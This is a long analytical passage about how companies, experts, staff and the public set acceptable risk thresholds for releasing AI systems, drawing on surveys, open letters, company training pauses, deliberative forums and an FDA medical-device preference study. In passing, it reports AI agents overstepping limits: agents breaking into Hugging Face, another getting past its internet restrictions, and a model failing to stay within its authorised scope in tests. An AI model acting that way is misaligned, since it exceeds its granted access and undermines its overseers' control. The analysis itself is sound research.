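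The most important gap here is over Koessler and colleagues' advice to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which private-sector respondents scored at −0.08 and the others at 0.70. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large, even though a few of the 98 statements would show significant-looking gaps by luck. Companies may dislike the idea because it would expose how much risk they accept. A more innocent explanation is that these respondents, who worried less about the limitations of capability tests (0.67 against 1.46), thought capability thresholds could stand on their own. The gap is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular because, judging by the demographic figures, there were only about 25 private-sector respondents, and the participants who agreed to be named include people from IBM and the accounting firm PwC as well as Google and Microsoft.

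### Estimates of danger without a price

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons before revising their own. This one produced the figures that Thompson compared with nuclear power and aviation. For each kind of risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual and once for a future in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

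The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 16.6% for competition between developers. With pragmatic efforts, these estimates fell to about 12% and 7%.

These answers are all beliefs about risk, so an expert who thinks precautions would lower a risk from 21.5% to 12% hasn't said what delay or expense she would accept to get them, or whether she would go ahead at 12%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked risks by perceived danger and did no cost-benefit analysis. They also deliberately kept the description of the precautions short, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a licensing system for AI companies.

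The paper calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under many frameworks for managing risk. Many of the panellists co-wrote it and may well agree, but the questionnaire didn't ask them. It did ask who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The panellists judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible. Saeri and colleagues think the disagreements about vulnerability were mostly over facts, which better evidence could settle, and those about responsibility mostly over values. A question about acceptable risk would have raised the same disagreements over values.

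Some experts nominated themselves for the panel. The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for such a survey worry more than other experts. This kind of bias would be worse in a survey of preferences, because researchers can eventually check a panel's probabilities against events, but they can't use events to check whether a panel was unusually cautious about what it would accept.

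### Questions about balance and pace

Other surveys come closer to asking about a trade-off. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to a survey in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They found that 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits. In a British public survey that asked the same question, the figures were 57% and 28%. These answers don't show how much risk a researcher would accept, because someone who thinks the benefits outweigh the risks may be accepting a tiny risk for a modest benefit or a large risk for an enormous one.

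Only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. That is a fair point about priorities, but someone can worry most about disinformation and still refuse a 0.1% chance of extinction. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable profile, and each member had to decide what counted as acceptable.

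Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Only about ten were safety researchers, and they mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry respondents were more divided. Those who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. The two groups could therefore accept the same level of risk and disagree only about whether AIs can be turned off, just as Anna and David disagreed only about the chance of an incident.

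### What laboratory staff have said

If anyone has surveyed the staff of a frontier AI company about how much risk they would accept, the results have attracted little attention. A company may have run such a survey privately, or reported it deep inside a system card, the long report that accompanies a new model. Conjecture (2023), a small AI company, published a poll of 23 employees that asked for the probability of human extinction from advanced AI and the arrival date of AGI. Like the public polls on extinction, it did not ask how much risk respondents would accept.

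In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk.

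Keeping his job does not show that Nanda accepts a 10% chance of extinction in return for AI's benefits or his salary, because his resignation would not remove the risk. Suppose the risk is 10% if he stays and 10.01% if he leaves (both figures are invented). Then even Felix, who refuses to trade any chance of extinction for a benefit, should stay if he had Nanda's job.

Resignations are just as hard to interpret. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he went before his equity had vested, so leaving presumably cost him money. That is evidence of how strongly he felt, but not of what probability of catastrophe he would have tolerated. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies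 may be racing towards catastrophe, so people with similar views of the danger can evidently make opposite decisions about their jobs.

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* also reports complaints that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are and will put profit before safety.

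The first complaint is about beliefs, so outside testers might settle it. The second is about preferences, which more testing won't change.

### A thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The 1,134 people who signed on the first day included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

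The Decoder noted that the letter calls for the ability to slow development if needed, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagree with each other. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the letter's purpose as slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". A risk threshold would define when it becomes necessary. Without one, a signature mainly shows that the person wants the option to slow development, since somebody who would use it at a 0.01% risk of catastrophe and somebody who would wait until 20% can sign the same text.

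An AI lab employee who signs a letter calling for a slowdown may be showing what she would accept if other labs slowed down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories acknowledge no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Suppose that Emma works at one of these companies and believes that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if every company races, 4.8% if only hers slows down and 1% if all of them do. She would give up her company's lead only if that cut the risk by at least one percentage point. She will therefore oppose slowing down alone, which cuts the risk by 0.2 points, but support a joint slowdown, which cuts it by 4 points. She can keep working at full speed and sign the letter without contradicting herself. But outsiders can't learn her risk estimates or her one-point threshold from her signature.

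Signing the letter was also fairly safe for many employees. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. A day after the letter was published, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They may have feared their managers despite the endorsements, worked for a company that hadn't endorsed the letter, or wanted to avoid attention online. The employees who didn't sign are even harder to interpret, since they include people who oppose any slowdown, people who found the letter too weak and people who never saw it.

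### Reading a limit from a pause

A company gives something up when it pauses work, so a pause should be better evidence than a signature. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported another training pause at OpenAI. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic paused general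 releases in November.

OpenAI had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. In a threshold exercise, accepting one release and refusing the next would place OpenAI's limit between the two levels of risk. To interpret the actual decisions this way, an outsider would need a probability of harm for each model, and nothing else could have changed between the decisions. But a US senator opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach within days of the first release, and another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions later that month.

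A simple model shows how much such changes can matter. Suppose a company cares only about its own money. It gains G from a release and loses L if there is a serious incident, which happens with probability p. It releases the model if G is greater than p × L, so the highest risk it will take is G/L. In this invented case, the incident does $50 billion of damage, most of it to outsiders:

| Situation | Gain from release | Company's own loss | Highest risk it will take |
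|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| A rival is about to win over its customers | $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% |
| New lawsuits double the cost of an incident | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| The company must pay for all the damage | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% |

The limit ranges from 2% to 40%, even though the harm from the incident, and everyone's view of that harm, is the same in every row. Damage to the company's reputation raises L, as a lawsuit does, but only if the public can trace the incident to the company. Executives presumably care about more than money, but an outside observer can't tell whether they shelved a model because they were horrified by what it might do or because their lawyers were worried about liability.

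A company may also pause because of new information. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra probably raised its estimate of the risk, and a higher estimate can stop a release even if the company's tolerance stays the same. A short pause can also make sense when the risk is well below the company's limit. If engineers need two weeks to cut a risk from 1% to 0.2%, a company that would accept 2% might still wait, because the delay would do little harm.

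At best, outsiders can infer from a pause the minimum value a company places on avoiding the harm. If a company knowingly gives up $100 million to make a serious incident one percentage point less likely, then avoiding that incident must be worth at least $10 billion to it. To calculate this minimum, outsiders need both figures and must allow for the risk that remains while the company holds the model back. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as IBTimes UK reported. The same spokesperson said that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which states a preference but gives no figure.

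Companies can defend continuing by saying that rivals would overtake them if they stopped. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports this defence, since its firms race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. According to SMARTmania, Irving thinks the companies could stop on their own and exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem. If he is right, their decision to continue is stronger evidence of how much risk they accept than they admit. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for a binding agreement, which gives his view some support. However, a company that can stop for a few weeks may not be able to stop for a year.

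### Why staff may not give their real limit

Asking employees directly would avoid some of these problems, but employees have financial interests too. Suppose an engineer holds $1 million in company shares, which will be worth $1.5 million after a successful release and nothing after a serious incident. If she considered only money, she would accept any risk of an incident up to one in three. Because her shares can't fall below zero, this figure is the same whether the incident shuts one hospital or a hundred. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the day Axios published the staff warnings. The timing doesn't prove that the warnings caused the fall, but employees who hold shares may hesitate to give another warning.

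Staff may also fear for their jobs. In a 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. Speaking up inside the company can also be difficult. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept their safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. If that is common, managers may mistake silence in meetings for agreement that a risk is acceptable.

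Self-selection biases the evidence on staff views in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. People who find the risk intolerable may never apply to an AI company, or may leave, so the remaining staff are probably more tolerant than the public. Those who talk to outsiders are probably less tolerant than their colleagues. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, mostly heard from those who had something to say, and ended up with many members of safety teams. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

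An outside organisation could get better answers by anonymously surveying all staff and people who recently left. It would ask each person how likely they think a serious incident is, and then whether the company should release the model if independent testers had put the chance at, say, 1%. It would give different people different percentages, as in the Chinese survey on self-driving cars.

Employees who don't trust a promise of anonymity could toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "don't release" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "don't release" reflects the employee's view or the coin. If 65% give that answer, about 50 of the 65 points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, and 15 out of 50 means that about 30% of staff object. The coin makes this estimate less precise,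 with a margin of error of about six percentage points for 1,000 respondents and 19 for 100, so the method suits a large company better than a single safety team.

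## Workshops and deliberation with affected groups

Workshops and other small-group methods let people learn about a subject, listen to others with different stakes, give reasons for their views and then revise them. A participant can ask what a serious AI incident would involve, or hear from a patient whose hospital has been through one, which a ten-minute survey doesn't allow. These methods suit unfamiliar risks, about which many people have no settled preference until someone asks. But the organisers also gain influence over the answers, because they choose the experts and write the briefing, and wording alone can shift stated preferences. Discussion can also push a group that leans one way further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarisation.

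If a panel opposes a release before a discussion and supports it afterwards, its members may have lowered their estimate of the risk or become willing to accept more risk. Organisers can tell which only if they ask members, both before and after the discussion, how large they think the risk is and how much they would accept.

### How the methods work

For a citizens' jury, organisers draw one or two dozen people by lot, usually balancing the group by age, sex and education. They give the jurors a specific question, such as whether a company should release its AI agent to anyone who pays. Over several days the jurors hear witnesses with opposing views, question them and deliberate with a facilitator. They then write recommendations with reasons. A joint verdict can hide how much risk each juror would accept, so organisers who want to know this have to ask each juror privately.

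Citizens' panels and assemblies work in a similar way with more people. In one example, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries discussed democracy and AI over three sessions, then gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

A deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures how opinions change through deliberation and doesn't aim for a verdict. Organisers survey a random sample, then give participants a balanced briefing and have them discuss it in moderated groups. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other. Participants then answer the original survey again in private. Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating, which shows how far opinion would have moved anyway.

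In a participatory value evaluation, developed by researchers at Delft University of Technology, each participant sees a list of policies with their effects and costs, chooses a package that fits within a fixed budget, and explains the choice, usually online. In 2020, about 30,000 people in the Netherlands used this method to advise on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, with a cap on extra pressure on the health system instead of a budget.

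The AI company could set a cap of 1% on the chance of a serious incident in a year. Suppose letting the agent browse the open web adds 0.4 percentage points, running code adds 0.5, using saved passwords adds 0.6 and sending messages without approval adds 0.3. All four together would add 1.8 points, so every participant has to leave something out. Emma might choose browsing and code, for a total of 0.9. Clara might allow only messages, for a total of 0.3, which suggests that her own limit is well below 1%. Researchers can use many such packages to estimate how much people value each function, much as they do in a choice experiment.

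However, the organisers set the cap. A participant who uses all of it might have accepted more risk, or might assume that 1% must be safe because an official chose it. Some versions let participants enlarge the budget at a stated cost, such as higher taxes. An AI version could let them choose the cap and show them which functions they would lose by lowering it.

### Twenty-six people and a credit-rating system

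Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI expertise to decide whether a credit-rating system treats applicants fairly, a job that usually falls to specialists. They recruited 30 people through social media and university channels. Each spent about 110 minutes alone with a researcher, so participants learned about the system but didn't hear each other's reasons. The system used 20 features, such as age, savings and whether an applicant had given a telephone number, to predict whether that person had good credit. It was right for 76% of the 200 applicants in the test data. The researchers didn't tell participants how the system would rate them personally, because people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them.

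Luo and colleagues analysed the answers of 26 of their 30 participants. They left out four who judged fairness by whether the system used the right information to work out who could afford a loan, while the study was about whether its results were fair. That view of fairness is reasonable, and leaving it out makes the participants look more willing to accept the specialists' framing than they were.

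Participants first chose and ranked the features on which the system should not discriminate. Specialists who work with this dataset often check only age, gender and foreign-worker status. The participants chose six features on average and 19 of the 20 between them. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most common choices, with 21 participants each, followed by age with 20. But 15 also chose the telephone number, which one of them called "just nonsense" as a data point, and 12 chose the number of dependants.

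Participants then paired features with a fairness metric, a way of measuring how unequal the results are. They could pick from eight metrics or design their own. The most popular, chosen in 31 of the 128 pairings, was counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant's rating stay the same if only the feature in question changes. Another 28 pairings used a custom metric, usually a combination of existing ones. For the foreign-worker feature, the most common choice was equalized odds, which requires that foreign and native applicants with good credit have the same chance of a good rating, and that foreign and native applicants with bad credit do too. Nobody chose demographic parity, a favourite of specialists, which requires the same share of each group to receive a good rating. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features.

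For each pairing, the researcher asked, "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" Participants answered with a percentage from 0% to 100%. For counterfactual fairness, a limit of 5% means that changing the feature may alter the ratings of at most 5% of applicants. For the group metrics, it means that the rates for two groups may differ by at most five percentage points.

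| Feature and metric | People | Individual limits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker, equalized odds | 5 | 1% to 5% | 3.2% |
| Dependants, conditional statistical parity (equal rates among otherwise similar applicants) | 3 | 0.5% to 5% | 3.5% |
| Telephone, counterfactual fairness | 6 | 0% to 10% | 4.75% |
| Age, counterfactual fairness | 5 | 0%, 3%, 5% and two that average 11% | 6% |

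Luo and colleagues contrast these limits with the 10% or 20% that specialists commonly allow. The average limits were strict, but individual limits varied widely. One participant set a limit of 0.5% for all six of her features, while another allowed 40% for gender, foreign-worker status and the purpose of the loan.

The comparison with specialists is also indirect, because the 20% comes from a legal benchmark that requires one group's rate of good ratings to be at least 80% of the other's. If 70% of men get a good rating, at least 56% of women must, which allows a gap of 14 percentage points. If only 10% of men do, the benchmark allows a gap of two points, which is stricter than most participants' limits. The benchmark also applies to demographic parity, the metric that no participant chose.

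The test data included too few people to check some of the limits reliably. Among applicants who had been employed for more than four years, the system gave a good rating to 74 of 81 men and 14 of 15 women. If one fewer woman had received a good rating, a two-point gap in women's favour would have become a gap of almost five points against them. One applicant's rating could therefore determine whether the system met a limit of 3.5%.

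A more serious weakness is that the question included no downside to a stricter limit. Making a credit model fairer by one metric can make it less accurate or less fair by another, and a bank might respond by lending less. Some participants made a rough trade-off themselves, starting at zero and loosening their limits because perfection seemed impractical. The researcher also warned participants that metrics can conflict and let them reorder their priorities, and ten changed their rankings during the study. But nobody had to say how many good borrowers the bank could turn away to reduce unfairness from 5% to 3%. The limits therefore resemble the Australians' wish for aviation-level safety more than a maximum acceptable risk.

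A sample of 26 can show that people without training are able to set such limits, at least with a researcher beside them, and that specialists' checklists miss features people care about, but not how common a view is. Even if the sample were random and 20 of the 26 held a view, the share of the population holding it could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 89%. This sample wasn't random, since 29 of the 30 recruits had a degree and 19 were between 20 and 30. More than half had never applied for a loan.

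The list of metrics may also have influenced the answers. In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, 2026), 18 people described fairness in their own words before turning their ideas into measurable criteria. This reduces the list's influence, but the study had even fewer participants.

### Larger exercises with AI companies

The best-known attempt to let the public write rules for a language model comes from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its models to follow a list of written principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose principles and vote on each other's suggestions through Polis, an online platform. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and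 unusable entries.

Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a fair description of what happens within each group. A minority too small or scattered for the software to detect could lose every vote.

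Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. Participants didn't have to make trade-offs, because they voted on each principle separately and could support both more helpfulness and more caution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

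The public's model was a research model, but Anthropic also added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution of its product, Claude, according to the 2024 model card for Claude 3. The effect on Claude's behaviour is less certain. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

OpenAI ran an exercise more closely tied to its products, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts. The company compared their rankings with those that an AI model derived from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, though the model's earlier training on human preference data may have raised the figure. OpenAI adopted some changes to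 the Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Here too, participants judged each behaviour in isolation. They could say whether a chatbot should write erotica, for example, without considering children's safety.

Meta's community forums put more emphasis on deliberation. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about what principles should guide chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). Social Media Today reported that a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. A second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, covered AI agents, including how proactive and personalised they should be, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's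 *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

Microsoft, PayPal and other companies joined another forum in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a sample of 503 people in India and the United States, and covers how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. Participants in deliberative polls usually read arguments for and against each proposal, so they consider trade-offs. But they can rate every proposal highly, and a question about where agents are most valuable doesn't measure what chance of a break-in people would accept to have an agent.

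Broxmeyer (2024) writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can also use them. One of the organisers told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", and added that Meta would keep working out how to bring such input into its systems. Outsiders can't easily check this commitment, because if Meta releases a feature that participants liked, it may have planned to do so anyway.

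The Collective Intelligence Project says in *Global Dialogues Challenge* that its Global Dialogues reach thousands of people in over 70 countries. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that the organisers developed one round alongside the 2025 forum to find out how people would trade off values such as convenience, privacy and oversight. Nearly half of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports support for convenience "but not at the expense of control". This is closer to a trade-off than a list of principles is, but most real agents require users to give up some control, and it doesn't show how many hours of saved work would make up for one mistake that the user can't undo.

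The organisers hope the results will inform specific decisions about AI development, but they cannot make companies act on them. Their review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, says that oversight of AI exists in principle but "usable leverage remains limited".

### Who counts as affected

Organisers usually treat the general public as the group affected by a chatbot and recruit a representative sample. This works badly when a few people, such as hospital patients, bear most of the risk. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would contain about two people who are in hospital that day, and they are among the least likely to take part. A company that wants to know what patients would accept has to recruit them separately and report their answers separately.

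Practical choices also exclude people, including some who never use AI but may still lose a job or a week of hospital care because of it. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the bias would be small, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. About four in ten had not, although awareness was growing fast. They also couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

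Most affected people will never attend a workshop, but organizers can represent them in several ways. Randomly selected participants can stand in for people like themselves. A patients' association can speak for its members if it has asked for their views. The EU panel drew on more than 500 local events and an online platform for contributions. Civil society groups launched a campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, for local assemblies to feed into international AI governance and for everyone affected to inform the decisions. Children and future generations need someone to argue for them, but an advocate's guess about their preferences is weaker evidence than Clara's answer about her own.

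A representative panel also can't consent on behalf of everyone else. After a weekend of deliberation, its members know more than the general public. If they accept a 0.5% risk, that suggests the public would accept it after the same deliberation. But most people haven't deliberated, and many may still refuse.

### Consultation without power

In 1969 the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs. She considered consultation, the fourth rung from the bottom, a form of tokenism because officials can listen to people and then do as they like. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues similarly criticized machine learning for "participation-washing", in which a company uses public involvement to make a system look legitimate without giving participants any real control.

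The AI exercises are open to this criticism. Companies and their partners chose the questions and the timing, and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher up in its hierarchy of instructions. Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI. That is a strong claim for a process in which about 1,000 people ranked answers and the company decided which of their preferences to follow. But in its own account of the exercise, OpenAI raises doubts about the exercise's legitimacy and admits that it didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

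Organisers argue that consultation is valuable even when it isn't binding. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* that people affected by a policy should have a right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), a former governance official at technology companies, sees public input as a way to repair trust in institutions that Americans no longer believe can manage AI. He thinks it will bring AI into line with society's expectations, ease anxiety and increase adoption.

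Critics would say that easing anxiety and boosting adoption are what a company hopes to gain from a token consultation. The organisers' better argument is that participants' input has changed something even without decision-making power, as the disability principle and the revisions to the Model Spec show. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI also published their data, which helps outsiders check whether a company ignored a clear result. But these changes concern how a chatbot answers, and the companies gave up little by making them. None of the exercises gave participants a say in whether to release a model.

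A company that wanted to give a panel real influence could commit, before the panel meets, to how it will respond to the result. For example, it might promise that if most of the hospital patients still refuse a 0.5% risk after deliberating, it will either keep the agent restricted for six months or publish its reasons for overruling them. Someone else would also have to recruit the panel and write the briefing, because otherwise the company could influence the result.

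## Elicited preferences in medical and nuclear regulation

Medical regulators have gone further than AI companies in letting people's stated preferences influence product release decisions. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a weight-loss device after looking at a survey of how much risk obese people would accept. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have set numerical risk limits for longer, but officials and engineers chose most of those numbers, and the public mainly commented on them.

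### The obesity-device survey

Before approving a high-risk medical device, the FDA has to judge whether its benefits outweigh its risks. *Giving Patients a Meaningful Voice in United States Regulatory Decision Making* (Johnson, Beusterien and colleagues, 2017) points out that this takes value judgements as well as scientific evidence, and that physicians traditionally made those value judgements. Patients could speak at the FDA's hearings, but the agency considered their testimony anecdotal and hard to generalise from (*Patient Risk Tolerance Survey for Weight-Reduction Devices Supporting Statement Part A*). It therefore commissioned a discrete choice experiment from the research company RTI Health Solutions. The experiment cost about $300,000, including the FDA's own staff time.

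The researchers tested a draft on nine people in North Carolina. According to Gonzalez, Johnson and Hauber (2012), in *Medical Device Decision Analysis*, most early interviewees couldn't finish it in the time allowed because each imaginary device had 11 features, so the researchers cut three. They also proposed dropping the smallest weight loss, 5%, which interviewees did not consider worth a device, and raising the highest risk of death to 10%. That is far above the 2% the researchers considered clinically relevant, but some interviewees would have accepted more than the draft's maximum because they thought staying obese could kill them too.

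A harder problem was that nearly everyone expected to do better than average. Interviewees saw the device as "a jump start" and assumed their own effort would add to the result. Someone who seems to accept a risk of death for a 60-pound weight loss may be accepting it for the 80 pounds she expects to lose, so she can seem more tolerant of risk than she is. Gonzalez and colleagues didn't believe they could prevent this, so they added questions about how much weight people expected to lose, and for how long, to correct for it. A survey about AI agents could have the same problem if managers assume they would supervise an agent better than other firms do.

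The plan for the full survey, *Patient Risk Tolerance Survey for Weight-Reduction Devices* (2012), had 120 pairs of devices, of which each person would see eight. The devices differed in:

- how much weight people lose and how long they keep it off
- the type of operation and the diet that follows it
- how long side effects last and how likely serious ones are
- the effect on weight-related diseases
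- the risk of death

After each choice, respondents said whether they would get the device if it were available. They came from a national panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses, rather than relying on volunteers, and gives them internet access if they need it.

*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reports the answers of 540 American adults with obesity (a body mass index of at least 30). The planned analysis used a random-parameters logit, which lets preferences differ between people and estimates how widely they vary. This allowed the researchers to describe cautious and risk-tolerant patients separately. They used the results to build a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss a patient would require to accept a device's risks, or the highest risk of death she would accept for a given weight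 loss.

In the main example, a risk-tolerant patient accepts a 0.01% risk of death in return for a weight loss of about 10% that lasts five years. That is about 26 pounds for someone who weighs 264 pounds, the average among the nine interviewees. A more cautious patient would want to lose more weight for the same risk. If the final survey did show risks of up to 10%, the 0.01% figure is at the bottom of the range. In the arthritis survey, people seemed to react more to the presence of such a small, grave risk than to its size.

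### From the survey to an approval

In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro Rechargeable System, a pacemaker-like implant that sends electrical pulses to a nerve to control hunger. Its trial had missed the original target, which was for patients with a working device to lose at least 10% more of their excess weight than a control group. A committee of outside advisers still found that the 18-month data supported sustained weight loss, and agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. According to the FDA's press release, as reproduced by eNewsPF, the agency considered the trial, the committee's advice and the survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the risks.

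It is unclear how much the survey affected the FDA's decision. RTI International, the contractor's parent organisation, called this the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device, but conceded in *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* that nobody can say how much weight the FDA gave the survey. Medtech Insight's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reported that the agency relied on it "in part". The committee was already in favour, so the FDA might have approved the device without the survey.

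The survey's main example does not clearly support the approval either, because it concerns total body weight and the trial measured excess weight. For someone with a BMI of 40, the excess above a BMI of 25 is 37.5% of body weight. The device missed its target of an extra 10% of excess weight lost, and even that target is less than 4% of her body weight, well below the 10% that the risk-tolerant patient wanted. However, patients in the trial also lost weight for reasons other than the device. Drug Discovery and Development reported that some lost at least a quarter of their excess weight, which is at least 9.4% of body weight for a BMI of 40. Whether the example supports the approval therefore depends on whether one counts all the weight lost or only the part due to the implant. The example also assumes five years of weight loss and a 0.01% risk of death, and a safer device would not have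 to achieve as much.

Eric Volckmann, a surgeon quoted in University of Utah Health's *New weight loss device makes you feel full* (2015), wanted more research before recommending the implant to severely obese patients. He said that gastric bypass patients can expect to lose 60% to 80% of their excess weight, and that doctors know more about the operation's long-term effects. His criticism is of the device, but it also affects how to read the survey. A person who would accept a risk if the alternative were staying obese may refuse it if a more effective operation is available.

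The FDA approved the implant for a narrower group than the survey had covered. According to BioCentury's *FDA uses patient preference data to approve obesity device* (2015), patients needed a BMI of at least 40, or at least 35 with a related illness, and must have failed to lose weight in a supervised programme. These patients have more to gain than a survey respondent with a BMI of 31, so they may accept more risk.

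### What the FDA expects of a preference study

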